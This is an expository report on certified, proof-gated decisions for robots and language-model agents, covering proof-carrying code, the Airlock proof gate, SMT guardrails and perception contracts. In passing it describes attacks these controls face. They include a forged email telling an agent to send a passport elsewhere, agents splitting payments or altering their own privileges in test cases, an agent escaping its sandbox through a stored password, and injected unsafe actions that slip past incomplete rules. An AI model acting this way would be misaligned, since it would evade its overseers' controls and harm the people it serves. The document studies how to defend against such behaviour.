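# Certified decisions by AI agents when the facts they rest on are uncertain

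## What a certified decision is and what it takes for granted

A certified decision is one that a machine may carry out only after a checkable argument has shown that the decision meets a stated requirement. For example, a delivery robot may continue down a corridor only if an argument shows that it can still stop before the nearest obstacle. A software agent, a program built on a language model that acts through tools such as email and payment services, may pay an invoice only if an argument shows that the payment stays within the owner's budget. The approach comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that mathematically proves properties of programs and machines. A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, including cases nobody has tested.

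The *requirement* is the condition that the action must meet, stated precisely enough for a program to use, such as that the robot never touches an obstacle or that total spending never passes €2,000. A *premise* is a statement about the world that the argument takes as given, such as the distance to the obstacle or the sum already spent. The *certificate* is the argument from the premises to the requirement, written in steps that a machine can check. The *checker* is the program that goes through those steps and accepts or rejects them. A *proof gate* is a program that carries out an action only if the action comes with a valid certificate.

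Most of the disagreement in this field is about the premises. A checker can confirm that 2.3 is greater than 2, but not that a wall is actually 2.3 m away.

### Proof-carrying code

The arrangement goes back to work on operating systems at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. The kernel, the part of an operating system with full access to the machine, can sometimes save time by running a small program written by a user. One example is a packet filter, which picks out the incoming network messages that an application wants. Inside the kernel, a faulty or hostile filter could do great damage. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) proposed that whoever supplies such a program should have to prove it is safe. The owner of the kernel publishes a safety policy, which lists the operations that foreign code may perform, the conditions for each, and the state in which the code will start. A simple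 procedure turns the code and the policy into a logical formula whose truth guarantees that the code obeys the policy. The supplier proves the formula and sends the proof with the code. The kernel computes the same formula independently, checks the proof against it, and only then runs the code.

The scheme needs no trust in the supplier, no digital signature and no further checks while the code runs. Tampering with the code or the proof usually makes the check fail, and if the check still succeeds, the altered code is safe too. The kernel's owner has to trust only the policy and the checker. A plain version of the checker Necula used takes a couple of pages of code.

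Checking a proof takes little computation because each step must follow from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules. The checker looks at one step at a time and needs no ingenuity, whereas whoever writes the proof must choose the steps from a number of possibilities that grows very fast. To prove something about a loop, for example, the writer must find an invariant, a statement that holds on every pass, which Necula called a very difficult problem in the general case. The checker is given the invariant and only has to follow the argument that each pass preserves it. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) reported a one-time check of 1 to 3 milliseconds for the proofs of its packet filters, and named generating the proofs as the main practical difficulty. Checking is "believed", in Necula's word, to be easier in general, but this is unproven and closely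 related to the open question of whether P equals NP.

The untrusted party searches for a proof by any means it likes, and the trusted side needs only one small program to check it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies this division of labour to AI agents. The agent, or a separate prover working for it, writes a proof for every tool call, and a proof gate checks the proof before the call runs. The gate blocks any call whose proof does not arrive in time, so it also refuses some harmless actions. No general procedure can decide every statement that an agent might have to prove, and a proof that exists may still be hard to find in time.

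Necula's theorem covers a program that starts in a state meeting the policy's precondition, for instance that a certain register points to a well-formed list. This premise is easy to satisfy because the system that starts the program also prepares that state. For robots and agents, the premises concern distances, prices, messages and people's wishes, which nobody on the trusted side controls.

### A robot that brakes in time, according to the proof

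Suppose a robot is moving towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². A body that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops, so the robot needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 m. Its range sensor reads 2.3 m, so the proof that it can still stop is valid, with 0.3 m to spare.

Now suppose the sensor overstates the distance by 0.4 m, so the true gap is 1.9 m. The robot brakes at once, as hard as it can, and still hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s. The proof's premise was false, but every step was valid, so any number of further checkers would have accepted it.

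Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, worked out the full version of this argument, with machine-checked proofs, for robots that steer along curves among obstacles. For obstacles that stand still, they allow the robot to accelerate only if the gap is larger than

v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv),

where A is the robot's greatest acceleration and ε the longest time until its next control decision. The added term covers the ground that the robot may gain before it can choose again, and the extra braking distance for the speed it picks up meanwhile. With A = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s this comes to 0.41 m. A request to accelerate would therefore need a gap of 2.41 m, and would fail on a reading of 2.3 m.

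Every symbol in the expression introduces a premise. On a wet floor where the brakes manage only 0.8 m/s², the robot needs 2.5 m to stop and hits the wall even with a perfect sensor. If the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, the person covers another metre during the two seconds of braking. Mitsch and colleagues can account for each of these explicitly by letting the designer enter the weakest braking that the specification permits, including a term for the top speed of moving obstacles, and adding the largest possible location error to the required distance. An allowance of 0.4 m for location error would have raised the threshold in the simple case to 2.4 m and blocked the certificate. But the 0.4 m and the person's top speed are also premises. They write that formal verification "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic".

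### From the model to the deployed system

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put the general relation into one line. Their subject is cyber-physical systems, machines in which software steers a physical process, and they separate two things that the word "guarantee" can mean. An abstract guarantee is a property of a model, together with materials that the designers prepared beforehand, such as calibration logs or training data. An operational guarantee is a property of the real system in its real surroundings. Assumptions, which are premises in the vocabulary used here, connect the two. Write m for the model, x for the prepared materials, w for the real system and e for its environment:

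If m and x satisfy the abstract guarantee, and w, e, m and x together satisfy the assumptions, then w and e satisfy the operational guarantee.

For the robot, m is the braking equation, x is the sensor's calibration log, w is the machine itself and e is the corridor with its wet patch. The proof establishes the first bracket but not the second. A guarantee proved of the model is therefore a reason to trust the deployed system only if the assumptions linking the model to the system hold.

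A certified decision turns out well if its premises are true, but it can also turn out well when they are false. If the sensor had read 0.2 m too far, the true gap would have been 2.1 m, and the robot would still have stopped 10 cm short of the wall without anyone noticing the error. A run of good outcomes is therefore weaker evidence for the premises than it looks, because a system's margins can absorb such errors for a long time.

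Li and colleagues count a statement as an assumption only if it would be true under some configuration of system, model and surroundings and false under another. That excludes "the environment behaves reasonably", which no event could contradict. It includes the assumption of no distribution shift, because a statistical test can show that the conditions of use don't match those in which the designers collected their data. The papers in their survey often leave assumptions unstated, including those about sensing, the kind that failed in the robot's case. Ciliberto and colleagues divide the link between record and world into two conditions. Fidelity means that the recorded state remains a true description of the world, and adequacy means that a world truly described by a permitted state is safe in the intended sense.

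### Where premises come from

Premises come from different sources, and a premise's source affects what kind of event could show it to be false and how soon. Ciliberto and colleagues use the example of a contract under which an agent arranges a family's trip and visa. Most of the cases below are modelled on that example, and the one with measurements involves a robot.

| Origin | Example | What could show it false | When |
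|---|---|---|---|
| Stipulated by the parties | The score from an agreed model counts as the hotel's rating | No observation; only a dispute about what the parties agreed | When they draw up the agreement, or in a later quarrel over it |
| Recorded by the system | The trip has cost €900 so far | A charge on the provider's statement that is missing from the ledger | At any comparison of the two, before or after the action |
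| Reported by a tool | The hotel has confirmed the room | A second query, or a notice of cancellation | Before the action, though the answer may change a minute later |
| Measured | The wall is 2.3 m away | Another sensor, or the next reading | Within a fraction of a second, or at the collision |
| Remembered | The consulate still uses the address saved last month | A fresh look at the original source | Before the action, if anyone looks |
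| Judged by a model | This email comes from the visa office | A person's check, or later events | Often only after the action |
| About what the user wants | The hotel nights should match the flights | The user's answer to a question, or a complaint | Before the action if the agent asks, otherwise after it |

Stipulated premises are the most secure, because agreement makes them true. In the travel contract, both sides fix a model and a prompt at signing, and the model's recorded score counts as the hotel's rating. The travel agency's agent, whose owner earns a commission from one hotel, asks for that hotel's rating and gets 5 out of 10, below the agreed minimum of 7. It asks again and gets the same recorded 5. Neither side can dispute the score as a term of the contract, but it can still be wrong as a judgement about the hotel. An owner can word a hotel's description to win a high score,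 so a hotel rated 8 may still not suit a family.

A record is only as reliable as the controls on who can change it. A payment ledger is reliable if the system enters each instruction before sending it and the payment service accepts instructions by no other route. A single charge that bypasses the ledger makes the total wrong, and reading the ledger won't reveal the error.

Reports and memories describe the past, and the facts may have changed since. Ciliberto and colleagues distinguish a record that a hotel confirmed a booking at a given moment from the claim that the booking is confirmed now. If the booking is later cancelled, the record is still true but the claim is false. A designer can make many premises durable by putting them in the past tense, but they then support fewer conclusions. For example, a confirmation issued in March does not entail that the family has a bed tonight.

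An agent can take every measurement and query every service and still have a wrong premise about what the user wants. Suppose a contract requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. The agent can then make bookings that each have a valid certificate but are unusable together. Asking the user would have resolved this, but only if someone had thought to ask.

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties record, for each remaining premise, who is responsible for it, what evidence supports it, and what happens if it turns out to be false. This seems workable when the premise is a hotel's promise to hold a room. It is less obvious who could be responsible for a language model's assessment of where an email came from.

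### Declining to act

When a system cannot get a certificate, it abstains, which means it declines to act by refusing, asking, deferring or handing over to a person. A system that always abstains is safe on paper, because doing nothing satisfies requirements such as "never touch an obstacle" and "never overspend", but it is useless. A claim of safety therefore means little without the proceed rate, the share of cases in which the system acts. The robot that Mitsch and colleagues model may brake at any moment and, once stopped, may stay where it is. A robot that did only this would satisfy their theorem on stationary obstacles, so they also prove liveness, which here means that a robot obeying the safety conditions can still reach its waypoints and get through an intersection. For software agents, Ciliberto and colleagues want evaluations to report completed tasks alongside violations and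 rejected calls, so that a gate that rejects everything cannot pass for a successful defence.

Standing still can also do harm. Mitsch and colleagues point out that a robot may stop where an oncoming vehicle has no room left to avoid it, and they prove a stricter property under which the robot leaves others enough space to brake. Similarly, an agent that waits too long to send a passport can cause a family to lose its visa.

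### Five answers and an objection

Researchers have proposed five ways of dealing with premises that nobody can prove in advance, and the robot with its reading of 2.3 m can illustrate them all. Its designers can declare "the sensor is right" as a premise, name who is responsible for it, and require a proof before every action. They can set a bound on the sensor's error and prove that the robot stops for every error within the bound. They can instead use probabilities estimated from past readings whose true distances they know. They can have the robot make a simple check before it acts, such as taking a second reading from another angle. Or they can let it drive, watch for signs that a premise has failed, and keep a basic braking controller ready to take over.

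Sceptics reply that this only moves the problem, because the bound, the past readings, the second look and the warning signs all rest on premises of their own. A proof connects a machine with somebody's model of it but cannot show that the model matches the world. Ciliberto and colleagues accept this point, citing a 1985 paper by Smith. How much the objection matters in practice depends on whether premises stay true once a system is in use, what is lost by abstaining when they are in doubt, and how certified robots, aircraft and software agents have performed in the field.

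## Proving each action from declared premises

An AI agent's good behaviour is hard to establish and can easily be disrupted. A language model may misread an instruction, follow an order hidden in a web page, or favour the company that runs it over the customer. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore rely on proofs from declared premises rather than on the agent's character. The parties state what must stay true, the agent proves that each tool call keeps it true, and anything nobody can prove goes on a list of premises, each with a name beside it.

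Every safeguard rests on premises, and the best argument for this approach is that a written list lets the parties judge them before they sign. The list concerns the checker, the tools and the contract, so it stays the same when a more capable or more hostile agent takes over the job. Better proof-finding software lets an agent justify more actions under the same test. If harm still occurs, at least one listed premise must have been false, so the parties know which premises to check and whom to ask.

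The usual alternative is a permission policy, a set of rules about which calls may run. Its author has to foresee every situation in which a permitted call could do harm. For example, a policy that caps each payment at €500 blocks a harmless payment of €900 but allows five payments of €500 that together exceed a budget of €2,000. Ciliberto and colleagues compare this with driving, where it is easy to say what a crash is but much harder to list every situation in which accelerating leads to one. Under their scheme, the parties only have to say which outcomes count as harm and describe what each tool can do.

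### From a contract to a statement to prove

Under the family's travel contract, the agency's agent has to arrange three hotel nights and a visa. It may never commit more than €2,000 in total, including fees. The passport may go only to the designated consulate, and every hotel must have a rating of at least 7. The agency earns a separate €300 once its agent completes the job.

The formal contract represents the situation as a *state*, which records everything relevant to the agreement as the tools would report it: money committed, bookings, ratings, disclosures and the time. A constraint C specifies which states are permitted. Each tool has a *model*, a relation D(i, s, s′) that holds if a call with input i, starting in state s, could pass through state s′. The model must cover intermediate states of the call and changes the call does not cause, such as a hotel cancelling. It may include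 states that never occur, but must not omit any that could. The agent sees only a *view* of the state, which here excludes the passport's contents.

The agent works inside the Airlock, a sandbox that holds the passport and the €300 and contains the proof gate. When the agent requests a call, the Airlock itself writes down the statement that needs a proof, so the agent cannot substitute an easier one. If v is what the agent sees, this statement, the *obligation*, reads:

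For every state s that satisfies C and has the view v, the model allows at least one s′, and every s′ that it allows satisfies C.

The condition must hold for "every state s", so the agent has to show that the call is safe whatever the hidden information is. It must also hold for "every s′", so the proof has to cover every allowed outcome. A booking service, for example, may confirm, refuse or never reply. The condition also requires "at least one" allowed outcome. The model of the tool that pays out the €300 allows none until the agent has booked the trip and obtained the visa. Without this requirement, an agent that claimed the money early could argue that every allowed outcome keeps the contract, which is trivially true when there are none.

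The agent or its prover writes the proof in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. While the Airlock waits for the proof, the world changes, and the Airlock runs its own control steps. In each step it takes fresh readings and, if further waiting could break the contract, ends the contract and refunds the €300. Each request therefore specifies the view it started from and a number n, and the proof must show that the call is safe after up to n control steps. If more than n steps have passed, the call does not run.

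Ciliberto and colleagues also prove that the obligation is no stricter than necessary. Any rule that admits only safe calls, given the same view and tool models, must imply the obligation. A crude tool model may still include outcomes that never happen, and the agent then fails to prove that a harmless call is safe.

### The premises behind the guarantee

The guarantee rests on seven premises. The failures in the last column are illustrations for the family's trip.

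| Premise | What has to be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checker | If the checker accepts a proof, the statement is true | A bug lets through a "proof" that 2,100 is less than 2,000 |
| Complete tool models | Every state that a call can pass through appears in the tool's model | After a network error the booking tool books two rooms, and its model allows for one |
| Safe start and control | The contract opens only in a permitted state, and the control steps keep it there | Control waits too long, and the deadline passes with the contract still open |
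| Faithful execution | The call that runs is the one whose proof the checker accepted | Another program changes the amount after the check |
| Fidelity | The recorded state remains a true description of the world | The payment provider charges a fee that no record covers |
| Adequacy | A world truly described by a permitted state is safe in the intended sense | The contract protects the passport but forgets the family's bank details |
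| Isolation | The agent can act only through calls that the Airlock admits | The agent finds a stored password and pays directly |

The first four premises yield a theorem about the record alone. The recorded state satisfies C from the moment the contract opens until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. This follows step by step, because the contract opens in a permitted state, each control step keeps the state permitted, and each admitted call starts from a state that its proof covered.

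The result holds for every agent because agents are isolated and can act only through their tools. If an agent could also act by some other route, the tool models would have to include everything any agent might do by that route, including breaking the contract in the middle of every call, so no call could pass. With the agent isolated, an engineer can study each tool without running an agent, and the findings apply to any agent that uses it. Sceptics question whether sandboxes hold in practice.

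### Why safety needs both fidelity and adequacy

A family cares more about its bank account than about a ledger. Let w be the world, meaning the actual charges, the actual instructions at the payment provider and the people who actually have a copy of the passport. Let ρ(w, s) mean that state s truly describes world w. A true description may be approximate. For example, "at most €900" truly describes the world whether the hotel charged €880 or €850.

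Fidelity then means that if ρ(w, s) holds when an operation begins, ρ still holds between the world and the record at every instant while the operation runs. Adequacy means that ρ(w, s) and C(s) together imply that w is safe.

The world-safety theorem combines the two. The Airlock opens the contract only with a record that describes the world, and fidelity keeps the record matched to the world through every later operation. The theorem about the record guarantees that the state is always permitted. So at each instant a permitted state describes the world, and by adequacy the world is safe. Without fidelity, the ledger can stay within budget while the bank account does not. Even a ledger whose entries are all correct can leave out what the family wanted to protect if adequacy fails.

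The theorem concerns only harm. It doesn't guarantee that the visa arrives, or even that a harmless request ever runs. Deadlines are a partial exception because the parties can write them into C. In the travel contract, for example, either the payout or the refund begins within 30 days of signing.

Part of adequacy can be proved. Once the parties have defined "safe" in symbols, arithmetic alone may show that every permitted state meets that definition. Mathematics cannot settle whether the definition matches what the family had in mind, but Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that a drafting program could help by showing the parties permitted but useless trips before they sign.

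### Choosing records that stay true

A premise in the past tense, like the hotel's confirmation, stays true longer but supports fewer conclusions. An upper bound can make up for part of this loss. For example, an agent that trades securities can record "the service reported €40 at 10:02" and count every pending order at its maximum cost. It can then use the old quote and the maximum cost in place of a current price, which nobody can guarantee.

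The Airlock enters each payment instruction in a register before sending it, because the provider may charge the account as soon as the instruction arrives, before any acknowledgement comes back. The entry stays even if the request times out, because the charge may still go through. The register also holds a spending limit for each instruction.

Other facts change within limits that a designer can allow for. If a metered service costs at most €2 a minute and a step takes at most five minutes, a margin of €10 is enough. A hotel reservation that holds until 6 p.m. can support a premise only until then, so the agent has to finish, renew or release it by that time. An airline may cancel a flight at any time, so the contract has to permit some way to continue or stop after each outcome. If a wait has no time limit, a price may change by any amount, and the agent may be unable to prove any purchase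 safe.

The agreed hotel rating, which counts as true by stipulation, is a record of the same kind. The state records that a fixed *expert*, either a model or a human reviewer, answered 8 when given these photos and reviews, and that stays true whatever the hotel is like. A verdict can't be used as a premise while it is pending. The parties can test the expert on borderline and hostile cases before they sign, and agree on when new evidence may reopen a verdict.

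In each case the doubt shifts elsewhere. Past-tense records and expert verdicts are easy to keep faithful, but it becomes harder to be sure they are adequate. A spending limit works only if the provider respects it, so the proof has to assume that it will.

### A budget of €2,000, with and without a hidden fee

Suppose the agent books the three nights as follows.

| Booking | Recorded cap | Actual charge, with fees |
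|---|---|---|
| Night 1 | €900 | €880 |
| Night 2 | €500 | €495 |
| Night 3 | €600 | €590 |
| Total | €2,000 | €1,965 |

Before the third booking, the register shows €1,400. The agent has to prove that the budget holds throughout the call, which means proving that 1,400 + 600 ≤ 2,000. The proof succeeds. If the cap were €601 instead of €600, the inequality would be false, and no sound checker would accept a proof of it. The agent doesn't need to know the exact fee, because the cap includes it.

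The step from the register to the bank account uses one chain of inequalities for each payment:

actual charge ≤ limit in the instruction ≤ amount reserved in the register.

The provider is responsible for the left-hand inequality. The right-hand one holds because the Airlock guards the payment credentials and writes to the register first. Proving adequacy then only requires adding up the payments, which gives charges of at most €2,000.

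The family has €35 left that its agent cannot commit, because the register counts caps rather than charges. The simplest register that Ciliberto and colleagues describe also never removes an entry. If the third payment timed out, a second instruction for €600 would bring the total to €2,600 and fail, even if no money had moved.

Suppose the payment provider adds a €45 currency-conversion fee to the third charge, on top of the limit. The provider then takes €635 under an instruction for €600, which brings the family's total to €2,010. The register still shows €2,000, and all three proofs are still valid. Fidelity has failed because the register is no longer an upper bound on the charges. More careful proving would not have helped, because none of the statements to be proved included the fee.

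A fee of €25 would have made the same premise false, because the charge would have been €615 and the limit was €600. But the total of €1,990 would have stayed within the budget, so the slack would have hidden the false premise, as it did for the robot that stopped 10 cm short of the wall.

The same overspend can also come from a failure of adequacy. Suppose the parties had defined the recorded sum as room prices without fees. The record would then have been true, but the family would still have paid €2,010. The fault would lie with whoever drafted the clause, not with the provider. The contract has to define what each entry means before anyone can say which premise failed.

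A designer who knows about such fees can include them in the tool model. If the provider's terms limit them to 8 per cent, an instruction for €600 reserves €648. The first two nights then take up €1,512, and the agent has to find a third night for at most €451. The 8 per cent limit is another premise that the provider is responsible for.

Ciliberto and colleagues distinguish four ways the parties can handle a premise. They can prove it from narrower ones, assign it to a party that agrees to keep it true, reduce the risk by testing and monitoring, or accept the risk openly. For the fee, the provider could promise to respect limits, and a mismatch between the register and the provider's statement could trigger a refund from money set aside. The refund would compensate the family for an overspend that the theorem had ruled out. The refund tool would also need a faithful record and an adequate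 rule of its own.

### What a signature proves

A valid digital signature on an input shows that somebody with the secret key produced exactly this message, but it is no evidence that the message is true. The sender computes the signature from the message and the secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An overbooked hotel, for example, can validly sign a booking confirmation that it may be unable to honor.

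For replies from a booking service, Ciliberto and colleagues distinguish two conditions. The tool that receives a reply must authenticate it and file it under the right request. The service must send only replies that its specification allows, for instance with the requested dates and a price within the limit. A signature supports the first condition, while the second requires testing or verifying the service. The hotel is responsible for a further premise, that it will keep the room.

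Signatures also don't expire by themselves, so a confirmation signed last month still passes the check today. The record therefore has to tie each reply to a request and, where it matters, to a time. The travel example also contains a forged instruction, an email that tells the agent to send the passport to x@visa.io. The owner of that address could have signed the email with a valid signature. The Airlock blocks the action without having to check whether the email is honest, because the contract approves only the consulate as a recipient.

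A signature is still good evidence for the modest premise "the holder of the hotel's key sent this confirmation", as long as nobody has stolen the key.

### Satisfiable is weaker than safe

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, spare the agent the work of writing proofs. They use an SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories), a program that searches for values under which a set of logical and arithmetical conditions all hold. If it finds such values, the conditions are *satisfiable*. If it establishes that there are none, they are unsatisfiable. The agent submits its action in a fixed format, and a fixed translation turns it into a formula. The solver then examines

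state ∧ action ∧ rules,

where ∧ means "and". If the formula is satisfiable the action runs, and otherwise the guardrail blocks it.

In one test case, the daily limit is 500, the agent has already transferred 350, and it asks to transfer 250 more. The rule requires 350 + 250 ≤ 500, which is false, so the guardrail blocks the transfer.

In that case the solver is given the whole state. Suppose instead that another program made the earlier transfers, and the guardrail has only the information that their total x lies between 0 and 500. The formula becomes 0 ≤ x ≤ 500 ∧ x + 250 ≤ 500. It is satisfiable, for example with x = 0, so the transfer would run. But if x is actually 350, the transfer brings the total to 600, which exceeds the limit of 500. The solver has shown only that the transfer is safe in some possible state, which may not be the actual one.

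The guardrail should ask the solver about the opposite case:

state ∧ action ∧ not rules.

If this is unsatisfiable, no state consistent with the record leads to a violation. Here x = 350 satisfies it, so the guardrail should block the transfer. If there were good evidence that x is at most 250, no value would satisfy it, and the transfer could go ahead. In logical terms, "state and action imply rules" has to be *valid*, meaning true under every assignment of values, and the same solver can test this. The guardrail should also confirm that the state and action are possible together, for the same reason that Ciliberto and colleagues require at least one outcome.

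In their safety proof, Wu and colleagues infer that the new state obeys the rules because the formula is satisfiable. Each action in their formal model has exactly one result, so this inference is sound if the recorded values fix the state completely. Only one assignment is then possible, so if some assignment obeys the rules, every assignment does. The inference fails if anything is left undetermined, even if it is only the outcome. If the agent has transferred 240 and asks to transfer 250 more, with a fee between 0 and 20, the formula is satisfiable because the fee may be 5. But a fee of 15 would take the total to 505, which is over the limit. Proof-Carrying Contracts avoids this problem because its obligation covers every hidden state and every modelled outcome.

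Wu and colleagues acknowledge a different gap, which in this report's terms is a failure of adequacy. Their method shows only that an action breaks none of the written rules, so if the experts forgot a rule, an agent can exploit the omission and still pass every check.

### Kinds of assumption and conflicting evidence

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, sorts assumptions by what it would take to remove them. The certificates are again in Lean and cover the computations around a language model, such as checking an answer against retrieved documents. The lowest tier contains the three axioms that Lean's mathematics rests on. The next tier contains standard theorems that Lean's library does not yet have in the right form, and the one above it contains cryptographic assumptions, such as that nobody can construct two files with the same digital fingerprint. Mathematicians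 and programmers can remove assumptions in these two tiers over time. The top tier contains judgements by models or people, such as a classifier's verdict that a document supports a claim, and Koomullil expects these to remain.

This complements the four treatments that Ciliberto and colleagues propose and is more specific about upkeep. Koomullil's collection of certificates contains five top-tier assumptions, each with the evidence a company should hold, the conditions under which the assumption applies, and a schedule for retesting it. For the classifier, that means trials on held-out documents from the same field, a comparison with expert labels, and a new test every month and whenever the model or the document collection changes.

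Lean can also list every axiom a proof depends on, so an auditor can reject a certificate that relies on an undeclared one. This check doesn't detect a badly written safety condition, because the condition is part of the statement being proved. Koomullil's certificates for agent actions use no axioms, but Koomullil cautions that this is not evidence that people chose the right conditions.

Premises may also conflict. For each claim in an answer, the classifier scores how strongly each retrieved document supports the claim and how strongly it contradicts it. The system compares the highest score of each kind with a threshold and labels the claim *supported*, *contradicted*, *contested* if both scores are high, or *unknown* if both are low. It releases the answer only if the supported claims carry enough weight and the contradicted and contested ones together stay below a limit.

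In Koomullil's example, a tool recommends a drug and reports 95 per cent support, but the drug's official label contradicts the tool's claim that the patient's kidneys work well enough for the drug. If the recommendation consists of 20 equally weighted claims, with 19 supported and this one contradicted, then 5 per cent of the weight is contradicted. The system withholds the advice if the limit on contradicted weight is 2 per cent and releases it if the limit is 10 per cent. Koomullil writes that a single contested claim is reason enough to abstain if the answer depends on it. The rule makes the system abstain in such cases only if somebody has given that claim enough weight or set the limit low enough.

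A record of past events can contain conflicting reports without contradicting itself. If a hotel reported at 10:00 that a booking was confirmed and a travel site reported at 10:05 that it was cancelled, both entries are true, because each records only what was reported. The conflict matters when the agent needs to know whether the family has a room. The agent must then prove that its next step is safe whether or not the booking stands, unless the contract specifies which report prevails. A status such as "contested" could signal that the agent needs to ask.

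### What the authors built and tested

Ciliberto and colleagues have published an implementation of the Airlock and Lean versions of their definitions and theorems, with checked proofs. They report no trials with working agents, and they leave it to a future evaluation to measure how often an agent finds its proofs in time, how much useful work it completes and how much effort it takes to write a contract. Many obligations in the travel example are short sums, which existing software proves easily, but that is little evidence that it could handle contracts with more hidden information.

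Wu and colleagues wrote 90 test cases themselves. In 30, an agent tries to get around a spending limit by splitting a payment. In another 30, it tries to change the rules or its own privileges, and the remaining 30 are legitimate payments. They ran six language models and got valid runs from five, for which the guardrail blocked every attack and no legitimate payment. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average, while a language model acting as judge took about 15 seconds, including the time to generate its whole answer. In a separate run of 12 rounds, an agent read confidential data on a simulated company network and then could not reach the public internet. Wu and colleagues call these experiments illustrations of the mechanism. Because the recorded values settled every case, the tests could not have exposed the difference between satisfiable and valid.

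Koomullil reports more demanding trials, including one on HotpotQA, a public set of questions with supporting documents. In that trial, the conflict check caught every contradiction Koomullil had planted and wrongly blocked 6.4 per cent of answers. A baseline that compared texts by similarity had to wrongly block at least 26.6 per cent of answers to catch as many. All six hypotheses for this trial passed, but Koomullil had revised them over several versions before the final run.

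Koomullil tested agent actions in a controlled file system. Lean-checked conditions stopped 67 per cent of the unsafe actions Koomullil injected, against 28 per cent for a list of forbidden patterns. Koomullil had set a target of 95 per cent in advance. The conditions stopped no harmless actions, such as harmless deletions. According to the logs, the remaining attacks got through because the safety conditions lacked clauses covering them, an omission Lean could not detect.

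## Proving safety for every possible sensor error within a bound

The premises of the family's travel contract are mostly records, which can be exactly right, whereas a measurement almost always has some error. Designers of robots, aircraft and cars therefore often assume only that the error stays within a bound, such as the 0.4 m allowed for the robot's range sensor, and prove the machine safe for every error within that bound.

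A proof of safety for every sensor error within a bound uses no probabilities. It holds whether the errors are random, all point the same way for an hour, or are chosen by an opponent who knows the robot's plans, provided that none exceeds the bound. With cameras, the same glare can spoil a hundred frames in a row, and a calculation that treats those errors as independent will greatly underestimate the risk. Testing alone is also a poor substitute for a proof when the safety target is strict. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) estimates that engineers would have to drive a car about 30 billion miles to show that its decisions cause fewer than one death per billion hours. They would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

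### What a perception contract requires

Error bounds are hardest to find for cameras. The maker of a laser rangefinder can specify its accuracy, but nobody can say in advance how badly a neural network will misjudge the position of a runway in low sun. Researchers have proposed the *perception contract* to address this problem, and *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) formally defines it.

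Let x be the machine's true state, such as its position and speed, and e the surrounding conditions, such as light and fog. The perception software turns these into an estimate o(x, e). A perception contract is a map M that gives, for each true state x, a set M(x) of possible estimates. It must meet two conditions:

- *Conformance*: for every state and every condition that the contract covers, the real estimate o(x, e) lies in M(x).
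- *Correctness*: even if the controller could receive any estimate in M(x) at every step, the machine would never leave R, the set of states that meet the requirement.

If both conditions hold, the real machine is safe. It starts in a state that the proof covers. Its real estimate lies in M(x), so the proof also covers whatever the controller does next, and the same argument applies to the state after that. The contract has to cover every state that the machine actually reaches. The proof is meant to determine those states, but a crude guess at them is enough to start with, and the proof can then establish much narrower limits.

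A car that keeps to its lane shows why M is a map and not a single number. Suppose the car is safe while its offset x from the lane's centre is at most 0.8 m. At each step the controller receives an estimate y of the offset and steers back by half of it, so the new offset is x − y/2. If the estimate is wrong by z, then y = x + z, and the new offset is (x − z)/2. Its size is at most (|x| + |z|)/2, which stays within 0.8 m as long as

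|z| ≤ 1.6 − |x|.

The car can tolerate an error of 1.6 m at the centre of the lane, but only 0.8 m at the edge of the safe strip. A single bound for the whole lane would therefore have to be 0.8 m, and a camera that is less accurate near the centre might fail it even if the car could tolerate its errors there.

Meeting one of the two conditions makes the other harder to meet. Any software conforms to a contract that allows every possible estimate, but such a contract can't be used to prove safety. A very tight contract makes the proof easy, but real software may not meet it. A contract that satisfies both conditions also divides the work. The vision engineers can test their software against it, and the control engineers don't need to know anything about neural networks. The proof also holds for any later network that conforms to the same contract.

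### How a contract is learned and refined

Li, Yang and colleagues learn M from data. They sample many combinations of state and conditions for which they know the truth, and run the perception software on each. One regression fits the centre of M(x), and another fits a radius just large enough to take in a chosen share of the estimates. A standard statistical inequality sets the size of the sample. To be 99.9 per cent confident that the true share is at most one percentage point below the share in the sample, they need

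ln(1/0.001) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 34,500 samples.

Strictly, the inequality applies only to a contract fixed before the sample was drawn. This contract was fitted to that same sample, so the true share may be a little lower.

A program then computes every state the machine could reach if the controller could receive any estimate in M(x). If all of these states stay in R, the contract is correct. If at some moment all of them lie outside R, the program returns a counterexample. If only some of them do, it splits the starting states into smaller groups and drops the conditions in which perception is worst. Using the remaining data, it learns a new contract that is tighter because it covers fewer conditions, and then tries again.

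So the program proves correctness, but only tests support conformance. The theorem needs every estimate to lie in M(x), not just nine in ten, and the tests don't establish that. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) is one of several papers that respond by building error rates into the model.

### Landing an aircraft by camera

In the first case study by Li, Yang and colleagues, an aircraft lands using a camera. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and angle. The aircraft follows a path that descends at 3 degrees from a height of 120 m, and it must stay within a series of shrinking boxes. The perception code is real, but the flight and the images are simulated. The strength of the ambient light and the angle of the sun vary. In the second study,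 a simulated drone flies through a course of gates in varying light and fog.

| | Landing | Drone race |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance the designers asked for | 90% | 70% |
| Conformance in the sample | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Safe runs inside the certified conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Estimates inside the contract during those runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Unsafe runs outside the certified conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

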